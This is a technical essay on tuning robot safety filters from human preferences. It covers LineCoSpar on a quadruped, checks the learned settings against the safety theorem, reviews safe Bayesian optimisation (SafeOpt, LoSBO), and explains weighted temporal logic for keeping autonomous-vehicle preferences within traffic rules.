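LineCoSpar comes from work on lower-body exoskeletons, which are motorised frames that move the wearer's legs. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) introduced its predecessor, CoSpar, which learned comfortable gaits from wearers' comparisons. CoSpar recalculated the score of every gait on its grid after each answer. With m values for each of d gait parameters, the grid has mᵈ gaits, so ten values for each of six parameters give a million. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues found CoSpar inconveniently slow with four parameters and unusable with five or more, so they developed LineCoSpar, which searches along one random line at a time, in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020).

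They tested it on six able-bodied volunteers, each of whom tried 30 gaits that varied in six parameters, including step length, step duration and pelvis tilt. The volunteers compared each gait with the one before and could also suggest a change, such as a longer step. The experimenters then had each volunteer compare their predicted favourite with four random gaits, without telling them they were doing so. The volunteers preferred the predicted favourite in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four volunteers preferred it every time, but another preferred it only once.

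The volunteers also had different preferences. A measure of static balance predicted all of one volunteer's choices but only half of another's, while a measure of dynamic walking predicted 12.5% of the first volunteer's choices and all of the second's. One person's favourite setting may therefore suit someone else badly.

The exoskeleton wearer chose from a library of gaits that engineers had computed in advance, so the choice affected only comfort. A user who chooses a filter's settings may also change what its safety proof covers.

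### From answers to scores

To estimate the score of an untried setting, the algorithm assumes that similar settings have similar scores. It expresses this with a Gaussian process, a probability model in which the scores of any finite group of settings follow a joint normal distribution. Before any answers arrive, every score has mean zero, and the covariance between the scores of settings x and x′ is

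k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2l²)).

Here σ sets how far scores typically lie from zero, and the length scale l sets how quickly their similarity fades with distance between settings. Suppose α is the only setting and l = 1. The scores at α = 2 and α = 2.5 then have a correlation of 0.88, so an answer about one is nearly as informative about the other. At α = 2 and α = 5, the correlation is only 0.01, so an answer about one score gives almost no information about the other. With several settings, each can have its own length scale.

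The user's answers enter through the logistic curves for comparisons and safety labels. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of scores r given the answers is proportional to

P(comparisons | r) × P(labels | r) × P(r).

The logistic curves keep this product from being exactly normal, so the algorithm uses the Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable scores and fits a normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature there. This gives each setting an estimated score and a standard deviation.

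Suppose a user compares a bold setting with a cautious one. The two scores are independent at first, each with variance 1, and the noise in the answers is c = 1. If the user prefers the bold run once, the most probable scores become +0.34 for the bold setting and −0.34 for the cautious one. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 1.18, so under the model, the bold setting has a 72% chance of being better. After five such answers, the chance is 96%.

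Suppose the user prefers the bold run once and then labels it unsafe, with the threshold β at zero and the same amount of noise. The bold setting's score falls to −0.07. The cautious setting's score also falls, to −0.41, although nobody labeled it unsafe. This happens because, under the model, every unsafe run is worse than every safe one, so a run ranked below an unsafe run must be even worse.

Labels are also less reliable than comparisons. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a software toolbox that combines CoSpar, LineCoSpar and a related algorithm. It sets the noise higher for labels than for comparisons because earlier studies found people's ratings less dependable. But the label is the only answer in which the user judges safety separately from performance. Cosner and colleagues fixed both noise levels and the threshold β before the experiment.

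### Choosing the next runs

Thompson sampling draws one complete set of scores at random from the fitted normal distribution and runs the setting with the highest score in that draw. Each setting's chance of being run therefore equals the probability, according to the model, that it is the best. The random draw gives other settings a chance to run, which matters because a setting may have the highest estimated score only because nobody has tried the alternatives. In the example, the bold setting would get the next run 72% of the time after one answer and 96% after five. Cosner and colleagues make three draws in each iteration to get three settings to run.

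To draw from the distribution, the computer needs the covariance between every pair of settings it considers. For all 13,310 settings, this is a matrix with 177 million entries, which the algorithm would have to reprocess after each round of answers. Restricting the search to a line makes the matrix far smaller. At the thirtieth iteration, it covers only the settings the user has already seen, at most 87, and the grid points near the current line.

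Each line passes through the best setting found so far, in a random direction. Along one line, α might rise while φ falls, and along the next, a and b might change together. If a good combination lies off the current line, the search can only find it on a later line. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues expected this to work well when people's scores depend on only a few combinations of the parameters, for example when wearers who like short steps also like quick ones.

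Filter settings have this kind of structure. If a robot drives straight at an obstacle and the measured value of h is ĥ, the filter limits its forward speed to

v ≤ (αĥ − φ − a)/(1 + b).

As with the wall robot, only the sum φ + a matters here, which leaves the search with fewer directions to explore.

### The quadruped experiment

Cosner and colleagues tried the method on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal between obstacles. The filter treated the robot as a simple vehicle with a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. For each obstacle it used

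h = d − R − ζ cos(ψ − θ),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, R is the sum of the two radii, ψ is the robot's heading and θ is the direction of the obstacle. The last term, with ζ > 0, lowers h when the robot faces the obstacle, so that turning away raises h. When the robot faces directly away, h ≥ 0 allows a distance as small as R − ζ, so R needs some padding if h ≥ 0 is to rule out contact.

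A separate walking controller turned v and ω into leg movements 1,000 times a second. The experimenters limited v to between −0.2 and 0.3 m/s and ω to 0.4 rad/s in either direction. If the filter found no admissible command, they counted that as unsafe.

The learning began in simulation, with 30 iterations of three runs each. The experimenters shifted the measured position of every obstacle sideways by 0.1 m to imitate a perception error. They then moved to the real robot in a laboratory. The robot located itself and the obstacles with two cameras, while a motion-capture system recorded the true positions. The user was satisfied after seven more iterations. The experimenters then ran three more iterations outdoors on grass. The user judged 120 runs in total, which covered at most 0.9% of the grid.

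The preferred settings (α, φ, a, b) were (3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.015) after the simulation, (4, 0.6, 0.4, 0) after the laboratory runs and (5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.02) after the outdoor runs. The robot navigated between the obstacles with each setting. The worst-case margins had kept the simulated robot safe but stuck. Cosner and colleagues report that learning removed this excess caution with only minor safety violations in simulation.

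In a head-on approach, the speed limit forces the robot to stop where αĥ = φ + a. This happens at ĥ = 0.37 with the setting from the simulation, 0.25 with the laboratory setting and 0.10 with the outdoor one. The user's preference shifted each time towards a robot that walks closer to obstacles. The outdoor α is the largest value in the grid, so the user might have preferred a larger one if the grid had included it.

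The experiment shows that a person can find a workable filter setting in about a hundred runs without understanding the mathematics. It doesn't show that comparisons work better than the usual tuning by hand, because no expert tuned the same robot. The account also describes only one user, and the exoskeleton results suggest that another person might have chosen differently. The experimenters did try the final setting on other arrangements of obstacles, and show these runs in a video.

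### Checking the learned settings against the theorem

The user's answers affect the filter only by determining the four numbers. The safety theorem therefore applies to learned values as it does to any others, provided they meet its conditions.

The disturbance part of the guarantee is h ≥ −δ²/(4φα). Cosner and colleagues plot this bound for δ = 1, which gives −0.14 for the simulation setting, −0.10 for the laboratory setting and −0.50 for the outdoor setting. The worst-case setting, with α = 2 and φ = 0.5, has a bound of −0.25, so the user's preferred simulation and laboratory settings protect better against disturbances than the "conservative" one. The outdoor setting is much worse because φ dropped from 0.6 to 0.1. Grass probably disturbs a walking robot more than a laboratory floor does, so φ fell where a larger value was likely to be needed. Nine outdoor runs may not have included a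 disturbance large enough for the user to notice the difference.

For a measurement error of up to ε, the theorem requires a ≥ ε(L_p + αL_h + φL_Q) and b ≥ εL_q, with the same Lipschitz constants as before. L_p is zero because this robot does not move without a command. L_h is at least 1 because moving an obstacle one metre directly away from the robot raises h by one. So with ε = 0.1 m, a must be at least 0.1α.

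Cosner and colleagues give the worst-case setting as (2, 0.5, 0.0651, 0.485), which makes a = 0.0651 and b = 0.485. But with α = 2, the theorem requires a to be at least 0.2. The two numbers were probably swapped, since a = 0.485 and b = 0.0651 would be consistent with the theorem. The version in the conference proceedings has the same order, so it doesn't confirm the swap. In either order, the required b exceeds 0.05, the largest value in the grid, so the user could not have picked a setting that meets the theorem's condition on b.

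That alone does not prove that the learned settings are unsafe, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If commands never exceed some size V, a larger a can stand in for a missing b. Write a* and b* for the values that the theorem requires, and suppose that b is less than b*. The filter's total margin is a + b‖u‖, and it has to be at least a* + b*‖u‖. For every command with ‖u‖ ≤ V, this holds if

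a − a* ≥ V(b* − b).

The limits on v and ω give V = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. This leaves open whether the learned values of a are large enough to make up the difference.

If the printed order is right, b* = 0.485. The simulation setting uses b = 0.015, and making up the shortfall requires an extra 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.235 in a. The α term requires at least 0.3, so a should be at least 0.535, but it is 0.5. If the numbers are swapped, b* is 0.0651, but the estimate a* = 0.485 at α = 2 and φ = 0.5 implies that 2L_h + 0.5L_Q = 4.85. The smallest requirements for the learned settings then come from L_h = 1 and L_Q = 5.7. For the simulation setting, these values give a* = 0.1 × (3 + 0.6 × 5.7) = 0.64, already above the actual 0.5, and the shortfall in b adds 0.03.

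| | Simulation | Laboratory | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred (α, φ, a, b) | (3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.015) | (4, 0.6, 0.4, 0) | (5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.02) |
| Bound on h from disturbances, δ = 1 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Least a needed, order as printed | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Least a needed, order swapped | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Bound on h with the shortfall in a, order swapped | −0.19 at best | −0.20 at best | −0.54 at best |

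The value of a is too small in every learned setting under either reading, so the theorem as stated does not cover these settings for a measurement error of 0.1 m. The guarantee weakens gradually, though, as it does for the wall robot. A total shortfall of s in the margin lowers the bound on h by a further s/α, which gives the last row of the table. If we keep the original bound instead, then with the numbers swapped, the settings cover an error of at most 7.5 cm for simulation, 5 cm for the laboratory and 7 cm for outdoors. If the robot's cameras located obstacles more accurately than that, the margins could have been sufficient on the real robot.

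The limits on the robot's speed cause more trouble than the margins. The theorem assumes that the filter can issue any command it needs. To satisfy the filter's condition when facing an obstacle with ĥ = 0, the robot would have to reverse at (φ + a)/(1 − b), which is 1.1 m/s with the simulation setting, 1.0 m/s with the laboratory one and 0.5 m/s with the outdoor one. The experimenters allowed at most 0.2 m/s. Backing away at 0.2 m/s still moves the robot in the right direction, so the limit may never have mattered in practice. But a lasting disturbance of more than 0.2 m/s towards the obstacle would push the robot steadily closer to it, and none of the bounds in the table would hold. The choice of δ = 1 is itself extreme, since the largest command the robot ever receives has size 0.5. The worst-case setting would also require a reverse speed above the limit, at more than 1 m/s.

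On the real robot, the cameras also estimated the robot's own state, which the theorem assumes is known. An error in the robot's position has the same effect as an equal error in the position of every obstacle, because h depends only on the distance and direction between the robot and each obstacle. However, ε does not cover an error in the robot's heading.

The researchers have described the result in conflicting ways. In the original paper, Cosner and colleagues say they "relaxed" the robust safety requirements and chose the settings by preference instead. They add that any positive values of the four settings still give some robustness, though the values used in the laboratory included b = 0. In *POLAR*, Tucker and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that preference learning can find settings people like "while still preserving safety guarantees". Cosner (2025) is more careful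 in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, and concedes that using machine learning to set the level of robustness "may sacrifice formal guarantees".

The calculation supports the original paper and the thesis. Tuning preserves the filter's form. It also preserves a guarantee against smaller errors, as long as the robot can carry out the filter's commands, but not the guarantee for the error that the experimenters simulated. The difference in wording may reflect a division of labour. Tucker (2023), in *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices*, lists the learning framework and learning simulations as her part of the project, while Cosner's thesis lists the robust safety theory as his.

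### What has come since

The experiment dates from 2022, and later work has improved the learning more than its link to the safety proof. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews methods that tune controllers from a small number of trials, and notes that most methods for learning from preferences were developed outside control and robotics. An alternative to Thompson sampling that is now common picks the pair of settings whose better member has the highest expected score. In simulated controller tuning, this satisfied users' preferences sooner than random search did. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) combines comparisons with measured data, so people don't have to supply information that a sensor can provide.

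*Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tunes the settings of a CBF filter using a numerical objective. A person's judgement would replace that objective. In one example, a simulated vehicle drives round a circular obstacle with three combinations of α and the nominal controller's gain, and all three avoid a collision. The combination that scores best on tracking error and effort passes closest to the obstacle, and another combination reaches the target sooner. Someone has to decide which of these measures counts before the optimisation can start.

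*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) simplifies the use of safety judgements. With its method, CrashPBO, the user can report a run as a crash, whether it was a physical failure or just behaviour they strongly dislike. The algorithm then adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed setting loses to every setting that has not crashed. This makes the same assumption as the safety labels, but needs no threshold β and no separate noise level for labels.

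In tests on mathematical functions, crash reports reduced crashes from 30% to 11% of trials and slightly improved final performance. Comparing each new run with the previous one led to crashes in 17% of trials and worked less well than comparing it with the best run so far. On real hardware, three users each tuned a small quadcopter's backflip in 15 trials, starting from the same setting, and ended up with a small flip, a round one and a fast one. With crash reports, 4 of 20 attempts to make a motor-driven pendulum swing itself upright failed, compared with 8 of 20 without them.

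These experiments tuned ordinary controllers without a safety filter, and Menn and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves a safety property for learning from comparisons. Its method keeps a running budget so that the total safety score over all rounds stays close enough to that of a known baseline. Limiting the total does not ensure forward invariance, which has to hold at every moment of every run.

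## Can settings be tried out safely on the real machine?

A search by comparisons has to run the robot with settings that nobody has checked. The safety of these trials is separate from the safety of the final setting. A search can crash the robot several times and still end with a setting that meets every condition of the safety theorem, or run without incident and end with one the theorem doesn't cover. With brakes of 3 m/s² and 1 m of clearance, the wall robot's certified range ends at α = 1.73, and seven of the ten α values in the quadruped's grid would lie outside it.

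Methods for keeping the trials safe are called safe Bayesian optimisation. (Bayesian optimisation is any search that, like LineCoSpar, uses a probability model of the scores to pick the next trial.) Their safety proofs assume that the experimenter knows in advance how sharply safety can change from one setting to the next, but in practice experimenters usually guess this.

### Trying only what passes a pessimistic test

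*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method. SafeOpt needs a safety score F(x) that the experimenter can measure by running setting x, a threshold β that the score must not fall below, and at least one setting known to be safe. For the wall robot, F could be the smallest clearance during the run.

After each trial, SafeOpt updates a Gaussian process and subtracts κ standard deviations from each setting's estimated score to get a pessimistic score ℓ. (Most papers write β for this multiplier, but here β is the threshold.) A new setting x′ becomes eligible for a trial if some setting x that is already eligible satisfies

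ℓ(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ β,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of F.

Suppose the threshold is 5 cm, the pessimistic clearance at α = 1 is 30 cm, and L is 20 cm per unit of α. Every setting up to α = 2.25 is then eligible. If a trial at α = 2.25 gives a pessimistic clearance of 15 cm, the eligible range grows to α = 2.75. From the eligible settings that might be the best or might make others eligible, SafeOpt runs the one whose score is most uncertain. It can't reach a good setting that lies beyond a band of unsafe ones, because it would have to cross the band to get there.

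The original SafeOpt uses one score for both safety and performance. StageOpt, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, separates the two. It first widens the eligible region using measurements of safety alone, then looks for the best setting inside that region. The second stage can use pairwise comparisons. This would suit a safety filter well, because sensors can measure clearance while a person judges how the robot moves.

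The first stage still needs measurements, because comparisons rank settings without showing where the safety limit is. If people prefer every safe run to every unsafe one, a setting that somebody prefers to a known safe setting must also be safe, but the person can make that comparison only after the robot has run the new setting. In 2018, Sui and colleagues knew of no algorithm that combined comparisons with safe Bayesian optimisation. The combination has remained rare on real machines. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* covers 110 hardware studies published up to 2025. It lists 16 that used safe exploration and three that used preferences, including the quadruped experiment, and no study is on both lists.

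### What the guarantee assumes

SafeOpt's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in the whole search uses a setting whose score is below the threshold. The experimenter chooses δ, for example 0.01. The theorem has four conditions:

- The starting settings really are safe.
- F has Lipschitz constant L, and the experimenter knows L.
- The measurement errors average zero, whatever happened in earlier trials, and never exceed a known size.
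- The experimenter knows an upper bound on the norm of F in the function space that belongs to the Gaussian process's covariance function.

The norm in the last condition measures how strongly F varies, with a heavy penalty for rapid ups and downs. It determines how many standard deviations the pessimistic score has to subtract. In the original theorem,

κ² = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ),

where B is the bound on the squared norm, t is the number of the trial, and γ is the most information that t trials could give about F. At the tenth trial with δ = 0.01, even γ = 1 makes κ larger than 300. Hardly any new setting could pass such a test. Newer formulas are much less demanding. They set κ to the norm itself plus a term for the measurement noise, so a function with norm 10 needs a κ of at least 10.

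### A looser rule for learning from preferences

Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, the algorithm that tuned the quadruped's filter, also excludes settings that look unsafe, but its test is easier to pass. It admits a setting if

mean + λ × standard deviation > β,

where the mean and standard deviation describe the user's estimated score for the setting, and β is the threshold for safety labels. Suppose β = 0, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. With λ = −0.5 the left side is −0.05, so the algorithm excludes the setting. With λ = +0.5 it is 0.45, and the algorithm admits it.

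Cosner and colleagues used β = 0 and λ = −0.5, so a setting passes if its score has at least a 69% chance of being above the threshold under the model's normal distribution. SafeOpt's pessimistic score corresponds to λ = −κ. With κ = 2, the required chance would be about 98%, and the setting in the example would need a mean above 1 to pass.

The looser rule still keeps the search close to settings the user has rated well. Every setting starts with a mean of zero, so with β = 0 any negative λ excludes settings that the user's answers give no information about, while a positive λ would admit all of them. SafeOpt starts from a setting known to be safe, but this algorithm draws its first three settings at random from the whole grid. In the quadruped experiment, those runs took place in simulation, where a crash does no damage.

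Cosner and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary LineCoSpar on artificial score functions, averaging the results over 50 runs. With the safety rule, the algorithm tried fewer unsafe settings, and its predicted best setting came about as close to the true one. Lower values of λ led to fewer unsafe trials and only slightly slower learning. However, the artificial functions came from the same Gaussian prior that the algorithm assumes. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* calls such tests idealised because they largely remove the risk that the model is wrong. A real user's scores may not vary as smoothly as the prior assumes.

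### Does the filter make unsafe trials harmless?

Cosner and colleagues accept some unsafe trials because stricter methods rely on worst-case estimates, which can rule out good settings that are safe. The safety filter also keeps running during every trial, so they regard an unsafe setting as undesirable rather than catastrophic.

The paper's claim that positive settings always give some robustness doesn't cover the whole search grid, because φ, a and b can each be zero. About a quarter of the combinations (3,310 of 13,310) have at least one of these margins at zero, including the one the user preferred in the laboratory, and ten have all three at zero.

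A filter without margins still offers some protection, because it continues to enforce the barrier condition for the surroundings as the robot measures them. For the wall robot with sensor error ε and disturbances up to δ, this gives

h ≥ −(ε + δ/α).

With ε = 0.1 m, δ = 0.2 m/s and α = 2, the guarantee is h ≥ −0.2 m, so the robot could hit the wall. Margins of a = 0.2 and φ = 0.2 would rule that out.

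Positive margins don't guarantee much by themselves either. With α = 0.5 and Cosner and colleagues' δ = 1, the smallest positive φ in the grid, 0.1, gives h ≥ −5 m, which would permit a head-on collision with anything in the room. At the other end of the grid, with α = 0.5 and φ = a = 1, a wall robot between two walls has no admissible command unless the two clearances add up to at least 8 m.

The argument therefore holds for only part of the grid. Unsafe trials were probably acceptable because the robot's top speed was 0.3 m/s, at which a collision does little harm. The same reasoning would not justify unsafe trials on a car at motorway speed, even with the same filter and grid.

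### When the smoothness bound is a guess

A team that must avoid all collisions might use SafeOpt instead, but its guarantee is hard to obtain in practice. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of replaces the calculated κ with a fixed number, usually 2, 3 or 4, so the proof no longer applies. To test whether this also leads to unsafe trials, they generated 100 artificial functions with norm 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run.

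| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, κ = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed as 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed as 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

Final performance is the score of the setting the algorithm would recommend, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the best possible score is 100%.

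With κ = 2, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function. Using the correct norm prevented this, but then almost a third of the runs could not explore at all, which supports Cosner and colleagues' complaint that strict methods are too conservative. Doubling the norm as a precaution stopped more than two thirds of the runs. These simulations of functions with a single setting show that the guarantee can fail badly when one number is wrong, even if the rest of the model is right, but they don't show how often a real robot would be at risk.

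Nobody knows how to find that number for a real machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) reports that engineers can't yet derive an upper bound on the norm from what they normally know about a system, and that numerical methods generally give lower bounds. A team can't adjust its guess by trial and error either, because the trials themselves have to be safe. The paper concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this bound.

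*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (September 2026) reaches a similar but milder conclusion. Most applications it reviews still fix κ at 2 or 3, which it says often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. It also cites an autonomous racing study that reported safety violations caused by wrong Gaussian process settings. It lists as an open problem how to choose κ and those settings before the first trial in an application beyond a laboratory demonstration.

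### Relying on a Lipschitz constant alone

LoSBO, the last row of the table, is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety test. If a trial of setting x gives the measured score y, and the measurement error is never more than E, then a new setting x′ is eligible if

y − E − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ β.

The proof is that the true score F(x) is at least y − E, and F can fall by at most L‖x − x′‖ between the two settings, so F(x′) ≥ β. This bound holds with certainty instead of high probability. The Gaussian process now only determines which eligible setting to try next, so a bad model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

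The score F leaves out random variation, such as a gust that reduces the robot's clearance in one run. The robot may therefore hit the wall with a setting whose F is above the threshold. Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the largest possible error, to avoid measured scores below the threshold. They intend this mainly to prevent false alarms, but for the wall robot it would prevent collisions.

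Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three settings, and a filter with α, φ, a and b has four. Fiedler and colleagues therefore offer a second version that searches without a grid and keeps the same safety test. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* avoids both the grid and the Lipschitz constant by judging safety directly from the Gaussian process, so its safety depends on the model that LoSBO was designed not to rely on.

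An engineer can understand a Lipschitz constant more easily than a norm, and might estimate it from physics or a detailed simulation, but the estimate still has to be right. In the comparison, the experimenters calculated the constant, L, from the artificial function and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown machine. Suppose a trial of the wall robot at α = 1 shows the clearance is at least 30 cm, and the team assumes L is 20 cm per unit of α. With a threshold of 5 cm, LoSBO allows a trial at α = 2.25. If L is really 40 cm per unit, the clearance there could be as low as −20 cm.

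Some filters may have no finite L. A robot heading for an obstacle might pass it on the left with one value of α and on the right with a slightly larger one. If there is less room on the right, the robot's smallest clearance could drop from 40 cm to 10 cm, however small the change in α.

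## Can preferences be limited to choices that are already safe?

With the methods described so far, a person may prefer a setting that turns out to be dangerous. A designer can avoid this by fixing the safety rule first and letting people choose only among behaviours that satisfy it. The safety proof then does not depend on the human data, just as a filter's guarantee still holds after the nominal controller is retrained.

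*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a stop sign to motivate limiting preferences to safe choices. Drivers sometimes prefer a rolling stop, in which the car slows down without fully stopping. That is illegal, and an autonomous car should stop completely even if its passengers would rather not. A system that learned only from comparisons could learn to make rolling stops. Karagulle and colleagues therefore write the traffic rule as a logical formula and let people's answers change only how the formula ranks the runs that satisfy it.

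### Scoring a stop

Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements have the form f ≥ 0, where f is a number calculated from the recording at one moment, and words such as "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually" combine them. If d is the distance left to the stop line and v is the car's speed, the stop-sign rule is

eventually always (d ≥ 0 and v = 0), and always v ≥ 0.

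The car must halt at or before the line, stay there until the recording ends, and never roll backwards. The paper prints x − x_stop ≥ 0 where this version has d ≥ 0. If the position x increases along the road, as it does in the paper's pedestrian rule, the printed formula requires the car to stop at the stop sign or beyond it. The formula may contain a sign error, or x may decrease along the road in this scene. Such details matter because the method guarantees only the rule as written.

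Each formula also gives a run a robustness score, which measures how comfortably the run keeps the rule or how badly it breaks it:

- The statement f ≥ 0 scores f.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

For the rule "always stay at least 2 m from the pedestrian", a run whose closest approach is 3.5 m scores 1.5, and one whose closest approach is 1.8 m scores −0.2. A positive score means the run keeps the rule, a negative score means it breaks the rule, and a score of zero can mean either.

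The stop-sign rule includes the condition v = 0, which means v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0. Its score is the smaller of v and −v, which is never positive, so every lawful run scores exactly zero and the scores can't be used to rank them. Karagulle and colleagues replace v = 0 with a yes-or-no signal equal to +∞ when the car is standing still and −∞ when it is moving. The ban on reversing needs the same change, because a stopped car scores zero there too. Lawful runs can then have different scores, while a rolling stop scores −∞ however slowly the car rolls.

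### Why weights cannot reverse the rule

Weighted signal temporal logic multiplies the scores by positive weights before taking each minimum or maximum. This can make one part of the rule, or one moment, matter more than another.

The paper's small example has two signals over four time steps, s₁ = (1, −1, −2, −2) and s₂ = (1, 1, 1, 2). The rule is "eventually (−s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0)". The two statements in the rule have weights 1 and 2, and the four time steps have weights 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2.

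| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −s₁ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| s₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Smaller of the two | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Smaller of −s₁ and 2s₂ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, times the time weight | −1.5 | 0.3 | 6 | 2.4 |

Without weights, the score is the largest number in the third row, which is 2. With weights, it is the largest number in the last row, which is 6. The weights triple the score and change the step that determines it from step 3 to step 2, but the score is still positive.

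Now suppose s₂ is −0.1 throughout, so the run breaks the rule. The smaller of −s₁ and 2s₂ is then −0.2 or lower at every step, and multiplying it by a positive number keeps it negative. The weighted score is −0.06, and larger weights would change only its size.

**Theorem.** For any formula and any finite recording, the weighted score has the same sign as the unweighted score, whatever the positive weights are.

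**Proof.** A basic statement has no weight, so its two scores are equal. "Not" reverses both signs. For "and", the weighted score is the smaller of w₁r₁ and w₂r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two parts. It is positive if r₁ and r₂ are both positive, negative if either is negative, and zero otherwise. None of this depends on the size of w₁ and w₂. The same argument with "larger" covers "or". "Always" and "eventually" are a minimum and a maximum over time steps, and the remaining operator, "until", is built from minima and maxima. Working outwards from the basic statements therefore keeps the sign right at every stage. ∎

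A run that breaks the rule scores at most zero and a run that keeps it scores at least zero, so a rule-breaking run can never rank above a rule-keeping one, whatever weights are learned. This is true even if the user answers carelessly or maliciously, or always prefers rolling stops.

The algorithm searches for weights that give the preferred run the higher score in as many pairs as possible. Only the ranking matters, and Karagulle and colleagues prove that weights between 0 and 1 can produce every ranking that larger ones can. In the example, weights of 0.5 and 1 for the statements and 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.4 for the time steps give a score of 1 instead of 6 but rank all runs the same way. The simplest search draws 1,000 random sets of weights between 0 and 1 and keeps the best. At the stop sign, it did at least as well as a gradient method and was much faster.

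### Tests with drivers' preferences

Eight participants each compared 50 pairs of simulated runs in a stop-sign scene, and 50 more in a scene with a pedestrian on a crossing. All the runs obeyed the traffic rules. For each participant, the researchers learned the weights from 35 pairs and tested them on the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits. The learned scores predicted 77.0% of the test answers at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing.

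A Bradley–Terry model reached 75.7% and 88.4%, and a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into two classes, reached 76.7% and 88.7%. With only eight participants, these small differences are weak evidence of which method captures preferences best. All the methods did worse for participants who answered inconsistently when shown the same questions twice.

The methods differed more in a safety test, which used one participant's stop-sign data. The researchers simulated 100 runs that broke the rule and paired each with one that followed it. The table shows how often each method ranked the rule-following run higher.

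| Method | Trained on lawful pairs only | Trained on unlawful runs too |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted logic | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 31% | 100% |

The theorem already implies the 100% result for weighted logic, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The other methods did worse than a coin toss when they had learned only from lawful runs, so a model that predicts preferences well among lawful runs may still rank unlawful runs above them. Training on unlawful examples helped, and the support vector machine then made no mistakes on the 50 pairs held out for testing, but it could still make mistakes on other pairs.

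An engineer could protect any of these methods by checking the rule first and ranking only the runs that pass. Weighted logic has the advantage of combining the rule and the preferences in one formula that existing algorithms can use to design a controller. The 2024 paper only ranks recorded runs and does not control a car.

### Asking fewer questions

Participants found comparing even 50 pairs tiring. *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024) therefore chooses each question based on the earlier answers. Its algorithm starts with a random set of candidate weights, all equally probable. After each answer, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the Bradley–Terry model with the weighted score as the utility. It then asks about the pair whose answer should reveal the most about the weights.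 With simulated users, it typically needed 10 questions to find the right weights, compared with about 25 when the questions were random.

Eleven people then tried it in a driving simulator. They watched runs that professional racing drivers had recorded, either approaching a pedestrian crossing or overtaking on a highway, and answered at most 12 questions per scene. The learned weights matched 94% of these answers. The weights also matched 79% of the answers to three further questions per scene, and 86% where the algorithm's confidence in the weights was at least 99%. The further questions compared the top-ranked run with the bottom one, the middle one and a random one, so some of these comparisons should have been easy.

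One result shows that ranking recordings is far from producing a safe controller. A participant's weights ranked one run fourth, but when the researchers added a little random noise to the recording, the run broke the rule and dropped to last. Karagulle and colleagues present this as a strength, because the score responds to violations at once. But a real car can't repeat a recording exactly, and the crossing rule requires a speed of exactly zero, so any noise in the speed signal violates it. A rule for a real car would need a tolerance, and the guarantee would then cover only the looser rule.

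### What the weights cannot express

The positive weights that preserve the rule also limit which preferences the method can learn. Even with these weights, a minimum or maximum never falls when one of its inputs rises. So if run A scores at least as high as run B on every basic statement at every moment, no choice of positive weights can rank B above A.

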